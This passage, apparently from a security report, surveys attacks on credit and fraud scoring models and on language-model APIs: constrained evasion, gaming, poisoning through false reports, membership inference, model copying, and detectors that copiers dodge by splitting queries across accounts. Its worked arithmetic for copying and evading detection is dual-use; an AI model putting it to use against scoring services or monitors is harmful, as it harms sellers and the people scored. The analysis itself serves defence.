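Much of the research on evasion began with images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly without touching the others. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that methods designed for images ignore the structure of tables and often produce records that could not exist. For example, such a method can change a payment card's type to 60 percent Visa and 40 percent Mastercard.

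The fields in an application also have to agree with each other. A $10,000 loan at 1 percent interest a month has a monthly payment of $332.14 over three years. If an attacker lowers the loan to $8,000, they must also lower the payment to $265.71, or the lender's software can reject the application before the model scores it. Applicants can't change some other fields at all. A borrower can overstate their income on a form but can't edit the payment history held by a credit bureau.

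Some changes that can lower a fraudster's score also make the fraud less profitable. A thief who orders a $90 lens instead of a $900 one may get a lower score, but steals a tenth as much. A domestic delivery address also lowers the score, but the thief then has to pay someone to forward the parcel.

An altered picture usually has to look unchanged to a human viewer. Fraudsters have more freedom in this respect. Lunghi and colleagues point out that investigators see only the few payments that the detector marks as suspicious, so a fraudulent payment that passes the automatic check doesn't have to look normal to a person.

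### How much protection the constraints give

An early study showed that these attacks can succeed but are much less effective against an unfamiliar system. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony trained a boosted-tree model on 1,000 German loan applications, then tried to make it accept 82 applications it had correctly refused. Standard attack programs failed every time because they stopped searching once the risk score fell below 0.5, but this model refused anything above 0.192. With the right cut-off, the attack succeeded on all 82, even when the researchers barred changes to credit history, age, guarantors, and sex and marital status.

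For one application, the attack only had to change the checking account entry from a balance below 200 marks to no account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A bank that held the account would notice, so the researchers were generous to the attacker in treating this field as editable.

They also tried the method on an unidentified fraud detector in commercial use. They used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower score than before and automatically accepted 6 (13.6 percent). With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 27 percent, but the result is still rare evidence that evasion can work against a live fraud model.

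In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of constraints much more carefully. They attacked neural networks with full access to the weights, and could alter each numerical field by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The table shows how many decisions they changed with valid records, averaged over three runs. The test sets contained about 26,800 loans from the American online lender Lending Club and 11,800 online card payments.

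| Constraints on the attack | Loan decisions changed | Payment decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| None during the attack, with invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0 |
| Main validity rules enforced at every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| The same rules, with fields the attacker can't edit frozen | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The attack in the top row produced few valid loans, mostly because it broke the payment formula. Once the researchers recalculated the monthly payment after each step, thousands of attacks worked. A lender that ran only the top-row test would wrongly conclude that its model was almost immune.

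Freezing fields had opposite effects on the two data sets. On the loans, the total number of changed decisions stayed at about 2,830, but every altered record was now valid because changes to the frozen fields could no longer break other rules. On the payments, most of the useful evidence of fraud was in fields that the payer could not edit, so the attack nearly stopped working. The risk of evasion therefore depends on how far the model relies on facts that the attacker can change. It is lower for file-based scores, as is the risk of copying.

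These counts can't be read as the number of bad loans approved, because they also include approvals that became refusals, which no applicant would want. Zeng and colleagues didn't estimate the monetary value of the changes. They also didn't test the constrained attack on boosted trees, which many fraud detectors use. A simpler attack that needed only the model's outputs changed 290 loan decisions by a boosted-tree model and 2,797 by a neural network.

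Another study of Lending Club data found less damage. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used 396,030 loans and let the strongest attacks change only income, debt relative to income, card balances and the share of the card limit in use. Before the attack, a logistic model ranked a randomly chosen good loan above a bad one 90.4 percent of the time. An attack with full access to the model reduced this to 86.2 percent and lowered the number of predicted defaults by about 7 percent.

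The two studies disagree about what an applicant can change. Zeng and colleagues assume applicants can't manipulate credit bureau records, while Niewzwaag and colleagues assume they can manipulate card balances. A borrower can't edit the bureau's record of a balance, but can change what it shows by paying off the card.

### When a higher score is earned

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement, which changes the outcome that the model predicts, from gaming, which changes only the prediction and need not involve lying.

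Suppose a borrower owes $6,000 on a card that charges 2 percent a month, and pays off $4,000 from savings. The monthly interest falls from $120 to $40, which leaves $80 more for other bills. The borrower's score rises, and they are better able to repay a new loan. If the $4,000 came instead from a brother who expects it back next month, the credit file would look the same and the score would rise by the same amount, but the risk would hardly change.

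"Piggybacking" is closer to pure gaming. A person with poor credit pays to become an authorised user of a stranger's card, so that the stranger's good payment history appears in their credit file. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) cites a 2020 FTC post that warned consumers against the practice and discussed a case the agency had brought.

A lender can use later repayments to tell real improvement from gaming. Suppose 8 percent of borrowers with a certain score default, compared with 4 percent of those with a higher score. If people who recently moved from the lower score to the higher one default at a rate of 4 percent, their improvement was real. A rate of 8 percent would suggest gaming, and 6 percent a mixture. The test isn't perfect, because people who manage to pay off debt may have been more careful than others from the start.

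### Is it worth changing the score?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the applicant's choice as a game. The lender publishes its rule, and the applicant then decides whether to spend money or effort changing their features. A rational applicant does so only if the change turns a refusal into an approval and the approval is worth more than the money or effort spent.

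Suppose a lender approves scores of 660 and above, and its loan would save the applicant $600 compared with the next best offer. Each extra point costs the applicant $20. Someone with a score of 640 can spend $400 to reach the cut-off and come out $200 ahead. Someone with 620 would have to spend $800, so they don't try to raise their score. If everyone reasons this way, the lender approves everyone who started above 630.

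If the extra points come from gaming, the lender can restore its old standard by raising the cut-off to 690, because only people who started above 660 will pay to reach it. But an applicant who started at 670 must now spend $400 to get a loan they previously qualified for without spending anything. If the extra points come from paying off debt, the higher cut-off is a mistake, because it turns away people who have become good risks. Hardt and colleagues' model can't distinguish these cases because it evaluates each decision against the applicant's original features, so every change counts as gaming.

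A model that ignores how people will respond to it can also lose much of its accuracy. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), accuracy fell from 81 percent to about 54 percent once people could respond to the model, when guessing would have given 50 percent. However, *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites evidence that real people's behaviour departs substantially from the rational model used in such simulations.

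The best evidence on real people comes from Kenya, where some lenders base credit on how applicants use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 people to use an app that imitated these lenders. The app offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings (about $10 at the time) for tasks such as using the phone like a high earner. The researchers also measured how hard each habit was to change. People found it easier to send more messages than to receive more, and easier to change how much they texted than how much they called.

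When participants learned the rule, the predictions of standard models became 23 percent worse on average. The predictions of a model that allowed for how easily people could change each habit became only about 8 percent worse. The reward was small, so people might try harder for a loan. Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation is already common among users of digital credit. But they also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons for saving in digital accounts, a response that lenders should probably welcome.

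Lenders often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) tests partial disclosure, in which applicants know several possible rules but not which one applies. On artificial data, a fully disclosed rule designed to resist gaming was 88.4 percent accurate and placed a heavy burden on deserving applicants. With three possible rules, accuracy rose to 99.2 percent and the burden was very low. Such clear results are unlikely with real borrowers, who may share what they learn.

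### False reports from clients

A client that poisons a fraud model with false reports can affect shops that have no connection with it.

Suppose the seller of the camera shop's score has records of 1,000 orders whose only warning sign was an anonymous connection, 76 of them fraudulent. A dishonest client spends $50, at 5 cents a query, to submit 1,000 more orders of this kind and reports them all as "not fraud". The recorded fraud rate for such orders falls from 7.6 to 3.8 percent. If nothing else changes when the seller retrains the model, the weight on anonymous connections falls from 2.5 to about 1.8. The lens order then scores 15 instead of 27 at every shop, and a shop that reviews only orders above 20 ships the lens without a check.

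The same 1,000 reports would barely affect a seller with a million similar orders. Rare features are easier to poison, and a single person's details are easier still. MaxMind also adjusts the scores of orders that share details with a reported one, so a false report could make an honest customer look risky at other shops unless MaxMind caught it.

Careless clients can also distort the score. If a shop reports every payment dispute as fraud, including complaints about late parcels, the model may learn to rate customers in places with slow post as riskier. If the shop investigates only disputes above $500 and reports the rest as honest, the model learns to rate cheap orders as safe.

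Laboratory results suggest that an attacker may need to control only a small share of the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter useless in 2008 by controlling 1 percent of its training messages. Banks that train a shared model through federated learning also lose some of the protection of comparing different clients' reports, because each bank keeps its customer records private and sends only proposed changes to the model's weights. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) warns that a malicious bank can design its changes to look normal, and the central server can't check the records behind them.

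### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Criminals have repeatedly distorted credit scores by supplying false data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the people behind a fraudulent credit-repair scheme used two companies that credit bureaus had approved as sources of customer data. At least two bureaus had approved Highway Furniture, a Brooklyn business, by the end of 2007, and New York Funding Group was approved in 2008. The scheme used the companies until 2009. *Investigators Bust Nationwide Synthetic ID Fraud Operation Involving Several CUs* (CU Times, 2020) describes a later case in which shell companies allegedly reported invented people as customers to raise those people's credit ratings.

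PYMNTS's *$200M Credit Card Heist Lands NY Man In Prison* describes a ring that ran up $200 million in card charges it never repaid. The ring used sham companies to generate activity for credit bureaus to record, and more than 1,800 addresses to make its false identities convincing.

These schemes put false histories into individual credit files, and the scoring formula, itself unaltered, computed high scores from them. Even later retraining on those files probably changed the formula little, because the bureaus hold so many genuine ones. But the schemes show that although a file-based score is hard to copy or to fool with an altered query, anyone the bureau accepts as a source can still distort it by supplying false data.

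Security companies have more experience of attacks on what a model learns. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) draws on his work against online abuse at Google. The most common attack on training data that he saw was "model skewing", in which attackers try to move the boundary between what a classifier accepts and rejects.

The nearest precedent for one client using shared reports against another is a disputed case from the antivirus industry. Former employees of the Russian company Kaspersky Lab told Reuters in 2015 that it had altered harmless files to look malicious and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. Competitors that relied on VirusTotal's shared results would then block the clean originals. Microsoft's head of antimalware research recalled that the company's program had wrongly flagged printer software in March 2013, according to extracts in Schneier on Security's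 *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* The former employees gave no detailed account of any specific attack.

Kaspersky's chief executive denied the story and said his company had been a victim of such attacks. But the head of its main Russian rival, Dr.Web, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose competitors that accepted shared reports without checking them. A shop could similarly report a rival's best customers as fraudsters. The rival would see only that its customers' scores had risen, not who had caused the rise.

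## What do the answers and the queries reveal?

When a seller trains its model on clients' reports, the training data includes information about those clients' customers, and the model's answers can reveal information about some of them. The seller also learns something about the scored person and the client's business from every query.

### Was this person in the training data?

Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. It works because many models fit their training data a little too closely and give more confident answers about those records than about similar new ones. The attacker must already have most of the record, perhaps from a theft like the one at 700Credit.

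Knowing that someone's data was used to train a general credit model reveals little about them, since millions of people have borrowed money. It matters more when everyone in the data has something private in common. Suppose a company trains a model on patients of addiction clinics to predict who will return to hospital within a year, and sells the scores. A life insurer buys access and wants to know whether an applicant, Daniel, attended one of the clinics. It knows his age, prescriptions and hospital visits, including that he returned within a year.

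The seller's API gives Daniel a 92 percent chance of returning. The model may have memorised his record, or his return may have been easy to predict without it. To find out, the insurer collects similar records from elsewhere and trains 200 models of its own, half with Daniel's record and half without. Suppose the models trained without it give him an average of 70 percent, and those trained with it give him 90 percent.

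On the log-odds scale used earlier for z, the average answer is 2.20 with Daniel's record in the training data and 0.85 without it, and the seller's answer is 2.44. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the seller's answer is half a standard deviation from the first average and 3.2 from the second. It is therefore about 140 times as likely if his record was in the training data as if it was not. If both groups had averaged 90 percent, the insurer would have learned nothing from the same answer.

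The conclusion also depends on how likely the insurer already thought it was that Daniel was in the data. If the insurer put the chance at one in ten, the answer raises it to 94 percent. A starting chance of one in a hundred rises to 59 percent, and one in a thousand rises to 12 percent.

### How often the inference is right

Researchers usually test these attacks on a group in which half the people were in the training data, which makes the attacks look more reliable than they would be in practice. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, correct for this with a formula. Let *p* be the share of candidates who were in the training data, *TPR* the share of those members that the attack identifies, and *FPR* the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies. The share of its positive findings that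 are correct is

*p* × *TPR* / (*p* × *TPR* + (1 − *p*) × *FPR*).

The table applies the formula to published error rates. The likelihood-ratio attack is the method in Daniel's case.

| Attack and training data | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Correct if half are members | Correct if 1 in 10 are | Correct if 1 in 100 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack, Texas hospital records | 86% | 38.6% | 69% | 20% | 2% |
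| Likelihood-ratio attack, Texas hospital records | 33.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 77% |
| Likelihood-ratio attack, shopping records | 4.1% | 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 29% |
| Attack using explanations, Texas hospital records | 82% | 18% | 82% | 34% | 4% |
| Attack using explanations, shopping records | 95% | 5% | 95% | 68% | 16% |

The likelihood-ratio attack misses most members but rarely mistakes a non-member for one, so it is more dangerous to the people it does identify. The review's only credit data set gave a weaker result. When half the candidates were members, 90 percent of those the attack identified as members really were, but that share falls to 50 percent when only one candidate in ten is a member. The attacked model was also 17 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new cases, a sign that it had memorised too much.

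The last two rows are based on *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) and on the assumption that the attack makes mistakes equally often on members and non-members. The attack needs only one query per person because the API returns a counterfactual explanation, which shows a change to the person's record that would give a different outcome. Training often pushes the boundary between outcomes away from the training records, so members tend to need a larger change. The attacker sets the threshold for how large a change indicates membership using a few dozen records whose membership they already know.

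On census data with only 14 features, the same attack did no better than random guessing. A credit score with eight to fifteen features is closer to this case than to the hospital data, which had 6,170 features. The number of features may not fully explain the result, since the census model was also about as accurate on new cases as on those it was trained on.

### Which models leak most

The type of model can greatly affect how much its predictions reveal about the training data. For *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients in a large set of emergency-department records. They then compared the predictions of models trained with and without each patient's records. With random forests, the predictions differed detectably for 93.5 percent of the training records, compared with 3.6 percent for a neural network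 and 0.8 percent for logistic regression.

An attacker who can query only one model may not notice a difference that is detectable between two groups of 100 models. But the effect sometimes extended to records from later hospital visits, which the models had not been trained on. The forests' predictions changed for 2.25 percent of these records, by as much as 16.7 percentage points. An attacker may therefore not need the exact record that the seller used.

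Evidence on boosted trees is mixed. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports an attack that identified 21.9 percent of training records with no false positives, against a model trained on shopping records with trees up to seven levels deep. Shallower trees leaked less. The model sorted records into 100 categories, which makes membership easier to infer than from a fraud score with two outcomes.

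In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) tested about 73,600 combinations of medical data, tree-based models and settings for predictions with two outcomes. The likelihood-ratio attack did significantly better than guessing in only 451 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.01, and in 97 at a rate of 0.001. Chance alone could have produced more positive results. However, three of the six data sets had fewer than 2,000 patients, so even a fairly good attack would have had difficulty reaching significance. The riskiest models had deep trees with few training cases in each leaf.

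Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, may bring the problem back. They are trained on millions of simulated tables, and the user then supplies real labelled records that they use for every prediction. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on two of these models, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, using maternal health records. The attack was almost always right for the most vulnerable records.

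This is a worst case, and the researchers were introducing a competing model that uses differential privacy. But the worst case is worth reporting, because an average can hide a few people with almost no protection. *TabPATE* (2026) also found leaks from this type of model, even when it returned only a category. By contrast, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no statistically significant sign of membership in the answers of a model trained on patients' histories.

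Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met all their conditions, which include working on an accurate target model that has not memorised too much, needing only moderate resources, and producing findings that are at least 95 percent correct when one candidate in ten is a member. They also argue that if the training data cover only part of a population, the matching record might belong to someone else with the same known details, while if the data cover everyone, membership is already known.

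A real attacker doesn't need to meet conditions this strict. A life insurer could turn Daniel away on a 59 percent suspicion. The review also covers only neural networks, and it counts an attack as computationally demanding if it requires several extra models, although small tabular models can take seconds to train. Its conclusion is convincing for a simple credit score trained on ordinary borrowers, but much less so for a deep forest trained on addiction patients.

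### Guessing a missing fact

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to guess the rest. Suppose a health insurer's model predicts whether someone will make a claim this year. The attacker knows that Ruth made one, but not whether she smokes. They submit her record once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, and the model gives a 30 percent chance of a claim for the first and 15 percent for the second. If 20 percent of otherwise similar people smoke, Ruth's claim raises the chance that she does to 33 percent, so the best guess is still that she doesn't.

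The calculation works the same way whether or not Ruth's record was in the training data, which is the main objection in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022). Imputation is a standard statistical way to fill a gap in a record from its other fields. The paper compared it with published attacks, using hospital records from Texas. Imputation and always naming the most common ethnicity were each right 72 percent of the time. The best attack through an API combined the model's answers with the statistics used in imputation, and was right 74 percent of the time. Some other attacks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

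But the imputation had plenty of similar records to learn from. In another test, Jayaraman and Evans picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. When the attacker had 5,000 similar records, 62 percent of the picks were correct without the model and 60 percent with the API. With only 50 records, the figures were 24 percent without the model, 33 percent with the API, and 50 percent with access to the model's weights. The model can therefore supply statistics that the attacker lacks.

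Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who argues that a more accurate guess about someone is a privacy risk even if the model never saw their record. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Deleting Ruth's record would protect her from membership inference, but it would hardly affect a guess about her smoking, because the model learned from everyone else's records how smoking relates to claims.

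### How a copy helps

A client that copies a model can study it without sending the seller any more queries. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack had reconstructed a recognisable face by adjusting an image to maximise the model's confidence that it showed a particular person. Through an API, this took about 20,600 queries per face, or more than 800,000 for all 40.

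Tramèr and colleagues copied the model first, using 41,216 queries. The model had ten times as many unknown weights, so the copy was approximate, but it was good enough to reconstruct all 40 faces offline, with results that looked the same as those from the original. Copying takes twice as many queries as reconstructing one face directly, but only about a twentieth as many as reconstructing all 40. It also hides the attacker's purpose, since the queries do not show whose face the attacker wants.

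The method would reveal less if used on a risk-scoring model. The face model had a separate category for each person, so the most typical input for a category looked like that person. The most typical input for "default" would be a composite of many borrowers. Some models do contain training records, and Tramèr and colleagues found that copying one such type, kernel logistic regression, exposed a great deal about individual records.

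A copy of the model can also help with membership inference. Hamdache and colleagues describe an attack, LoMime, that copies the model and then tests any number of people offline. Its strongest form needs up to a million queries, so it suits someone who wants to check a whole population.

### What a query gives away

Even when a lender requests a file-based score, the credit bureau learns who is applying for credit, with which lender and on what day. In the United States, when a mortgage lender paid for an applicant's credit report, the bureau could sell news of the application, with the applicant's contact details, to competing lenders and brokers (Meenan, 2026). The industry calls this a trigger lead.

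Sellers of trigger leads can argue that borrowers benefit from more offers. Beeston, who works at the lender Rate.com, told Fortune that the benefit was unequal because buyers of leads pursued larger loans. She said her clients with $100,000 loans received no calls. Lenders that lose customers to these offers have their own reasons to oppose the practice.

The U.S. Congress' *Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act* (2025) restricts, from early March 2026, when a credit bureau may tell other companies about a consumer who is seeking a home loan. When someone requests a credit report for such a loan, the bureau may supply a report to another company because of that request only if the company is making a firm offer of credit or insurance and has either the consumer's documented consent or an existing relationship with them. A company has such a relationship if it made or services the consumer's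 current mortgage, or if it is a bank or credit union where they have an account.

Meenan calls this a practical ban, but the exceptions are valuable to large banks. A bank with millions of account holders can still find out when one of them applies for a mortgage elsewhere, while an independent lender with no connection to the applicant cannot. Law360's *How Prohibiting Trigger Leads May Affect Mortgage Marketing* (2025) predicts that companies without such a relationship will ask for consent during the application, when people may agree without much thought. Mondaq notes that the Act does not appear to cover other credit, so a bureau could still sell the news that someone has applied for a car loan.

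Queries contain more information when the score is computed from data the buyer submits. Over a year, the camera shop sends its fraud-score seller most of its customer list, along with what each person bought and paid. The seller may also serve rival camera shops, and has to be trusted to keep the shop's data separate from theirs.

A case from 2017 shows how a service can expose one client's data to others without a break-in. Carbon Black, a computer security company, let its customers have suspicious files checked by VirusTotal. According to *Considering How Machine Learning APIs Might Violate Privacy and Security* (Lane, 2017), Carbon Black did not realise that VirusTotal's premium subscribers could obtain the files that others submitted. Any company or government agency with such a subscription could search them for confidential material. Lane does not identify anyone who misused the files.

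Lane blames both companies and urges API clients to ask how long a provider keeps their data and which partners can see it. Carbon Black's customers would have had to ask about a company they had not hired. A lens buyer has even less chance to object, because they may not know the shop sent their details to anyone.

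## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

Most defences make the service a little worse for everyone, because the seller usually can't tell a copier's query from an honest customer's. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call this trade-off between security and usefulness critical and note that there is no theoretical measure yet of how hard a model is to copy. Sellers therefore have to rely on experiments, which are most informative when the attacker knows about the defence and adapts to it.

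### Returning less

The simplest defence is to round the answers. In the earlier example, three queries to a model with weights of 2 and −1 and an intercept of −0.5 returned 0.3775, 0.8176 and 0.1824. If the seller rounds these scores to two decimal places, the same algebra still gives nearly the right numbers:

| Rounded score s | ln(s/(1 − s)) | Recovered value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | −0.49 | b = −0.49 | −0.5 |
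| 0.82 | 1.52 | w₁ = 2.01 | 2 |
| 0.18 | −1.52 | w₂ = −1.03 | −1 |

For the input (1, 1), this copy gives 0.620 and the original gives 0.6225. The seller would round both to 0.62, so for this input the copy is as good as the paid service.

If a feature can take any value, the client can also recover the digits that rounding removes. The rounded score changes from 0.38 to 0.39 where the true score is 0.385. The client can find that point with about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, which gives an almost exact equation.

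Rounding to whole percentages looks more promising for fraud scores, because most of them are close to zero. The four orders used to copy the camera shop's model would score 1, 8, 3 and 0 percent. The zero is useless to the copier because ln(0) is undefined, and the copier would estimate the weight on anonymous connections as 2.15 instead of 2.5.

But the shop can still copy the model for 20 cents by submitting riskier orders. A new customer's order scores 27 with an anonymous connection and a foreign address, 8 with only the connection and 3 with only the address. The order with both warning signs scores 12 if the account is more than a year old. From these four scores, the shop can calculate weights of 2.48 for the connection, 1.45 for the address and −1.00 for the older account, with an intercept of −4.92. The true values are 2.5, 1.5, −1 and −5.

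Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the probabilities returned by logistic models that sort cases into several categories. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on copying. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but the attack still worked far better than one that used only the categories.

Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding because it gives more leaves the same answer. Rounding the confidence values to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most trees that predict a category. It made no difference for trees that predict a number, because each leaf's prediction was already unique. The seller could round the prediction too, but that would be worse for clients.

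A seller can go further and return only a category, such as "high risk". For simple logistic models, this raised the average number of queries needed to copy the model from 41 to 827. For small neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 108,200 queries to reach 99 percent agreement with the original, which would cost $5,410 at 5 cents each. But Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found in *PRADA* that hiding the probabilities made no difference to how well they could copy much larger image-recognition networks. Probabilities are most useful to a copier that can solve for the model's weights, and these networks had at least 500,000 weights.

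Returning only a category also stops clients from choosing their own cut-offs. A shop that sells $900 lenses would have to accept the same cut-off as one that sells $9 phone cases. The API seller could let each client register a cut-off, but a client that can change it freely can find any whole-number score in about seven tries.

Sellers can also return less detailed explanations. Removing numeric multipliers would make a model harder to copy, but removing plain reason codes would probably achieve little, because the codes don't show how much each factor counted.

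### Watching the traffic

Query limits protect complicated models better than simple ones. At 2,000 queries a month, the slower attack on the 318-leaf tree would take more than four years. An attack on the camera shop's model needs only four queries, so no workable limit would protect it. A limit also has to be high enough to allow an honest shop's queries on its busiest day.

A seller can look for suspicious patterns instead of counting queries. Juuti and colleagues designed their detector, PRADA, to catch copiers of the time, who began with a few real examples and then sent thousands of slight variations. PRADA records each client's queries and measures the distances between them. For an honest client, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, but a copier's variations cluster together and distort it. PRADA raises an alarm when the fit becomes too poor.

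PRADA detected all the earlier attacks in tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs, with no false alarms once the researchers had tuned the threshold. It raised the alarm only when the copier began to send artificial examples. Real examples also produced better copies, so a client with plenty of genuine orders has good reason to send those and may never trigger the alarm. Juuti and colleagues, who developed PRADA, called robust detection an open problem.

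PRADA later failed on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original method to language model queries and found that it flagged 51.6 percent of honest users and only 49.0 percent of copiers.

Their own detector examines a batch of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or many. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the batch with past honest traffic. The difference between two batches is

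average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If queries in two honest batches have an average similarity of 0.60 both within each batch and between the two, the difference is zero. If a copier's queries have an average similarity of 0.70 to each other but 0.55 to honest queries, the difference is 0.60 + 0.70 − (2 × 0.55), or 0.20. The detector raises an alarm when the difference is larger than 95 percent of the differences between honest batches.

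The table compares this detector with two others that the researchers adapted to the same test. The Mahalanobis method measures how far each query lies from the centre of honest traffic.

| Share of alarms when copying queries make up | New detector | Mahalanobis | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the batch (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% of the batch | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
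| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| All of it | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

When copying is rare, most of the new detector's alarms can be false even though its false alarm rate is low. If a seller checks 10,000 honest batches of queries and ten batches in which a copier sent a tenth of the queries, it can expect 30 false alarms and about nine correct ones. Fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine, so an alarm justifies an investigation but not an immediate ban.

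Liu and colleagues also tested copiers that chose their queries to look more like honest ones. In a test on sorting film reviews into positive and negative, this reduced detection from 84 to 70 percent when copying queries made up 5 percent of the batch. It also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76 to 67 percent. Detection stayed at 100 percent when the share was 10 percent or more. The researchers warn that a more determined attacker might do better.

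A patient copier could also contaminate the detector's reference data, which is supposed to represent honest traffic. When copying queries made up 1 percent of that data, detection at the 5 percent level fell from 60 to 31 percent. When they made up 5 percent, the detector flagged 63 percent of honest batches and almost none of the batches in which 5 percent of queries were copying queries. Sellers therefore need reference data from clients they trust, but they must also update it as honest clients' habits change.

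Nobody in this research tested the new detector on risk scores. It could in principle compare orders instead of sentences, but the 41 queries needed to copy an average logistic model would make up less than 3 percent of a batch.

### Why splitting the queries works

Suppose a copier spreads 1,500 queries over 100 accounts, and each account sends 300 queries in total. Only 15 of each account's queries, or 5 percent, are for copying, so a seller that checks each account separately has little evidence to work with. On a subset of their tests, Liu and colleagues detected a 5 percent share of copying queries 1.2 percent of the time in batches of 100 queries, but 74.4 percent of the time in batches of 1,500.

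The seller could therefore do better by combining five of these accounts into one batch, but it has to know which accounts belong together. If it mixes all the queries, the copier's 1,500 make up 0.015 percent of the traffic alongside 10 million honest ones.

Copiers of language models try to hide these connections. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes pools of premium accounts that split requests between them to avoid usage limits (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*). Central systems route the requests through different APIs, cloud providers and resellers, and the advisory adds that some resellers automatically obscure information about the user. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model. If those queries were spread over the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found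 in the campaigns against Claude, each account would send about four.

eSecurity Planet recommends linking accounts through their payments, networks and requests, and warns that large honest customers can produce some of the same signals as copiers. Sharing such evidence between sellers would help, but competitors would have to exchange information about their customers.

Some copying may produce no suspicious queries. Lawfare describes unofficial resellers of access to Claude whose customers include students, professors and hobbyists. Some resellers sell logs of these customers' requests and Claude's answers to Chinese developers, who can use them for distillation. A detector that looks for unusual queries would find little, because the customers had ordinary reasons for their requests. An integration partner could likewise sell the orders and scores that pass through its software.

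### Altering the answers

A seller can also make some answers slightly wrong so that a surrogate trained on them is less accurate. Adding fresh random noise to each answer works poorly because, as *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) points out, a copier can repeat a query and average the results. If the noise typically shifts a score by 0.05, averaging a hundred repeats reduces the error to about 0.005. At 5 cents a query, that costs the copier $5 per input.

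The paper's own defence is for services that turn predicted costs into a recommended decision. It changes the recommendation only when two options are nearly tied, and stores its choice so repeating the query reveals nothing more.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) summarises several other methods. Prediction poisoning adds errors designed to push the surrogate's training as far as possible in the wrong direction. Adaptive misinformation changes answers near the boundary between two categories, where a copier learns most. A third method leaves the answers correct but makes the client's computer solve a puzzle before each query. Copying then takes more computing time, but honest clients are delayed too, such as a shop waiting for a score while a customer is at the checkout.

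Stronger alterations harm honest clients more. The seller also has to adjust the strength by hand for each model, because the effect on a surrogate depends on the model's design (*Caliber*, 2026). If a copier's queries look ordinary, the seller has to treat all queries alike (*MISLEADER*, 2025), so honest clients receive altered answers too.

US agencies recommend that sellers alter the answers they give to customers suspected of copying a language model. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they suggest giving shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a different style. The seller would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the suspect, because a copier that knew could switch to another account.

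The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that every false positive leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know it. SecureWorld adds that heavy users may now wonder whether a seller is quietly giving them worse answers. However, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies recommend degrading answers only when a seller is highly confident that a request is malicious.

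That condition helps, but detectors still make mistakes. If a seller altered answers after every alarm from Liu and colleagues' detector, the 30 false alarms in the earlier example would affect 45,000 queries from honest customers. A different but correct explanation would do a customer little harm, while shallower reasoning could leave an error in their software. Copiers may notice the changes anyway, since the agencies report that copiers already run quality checks to detect such defences.

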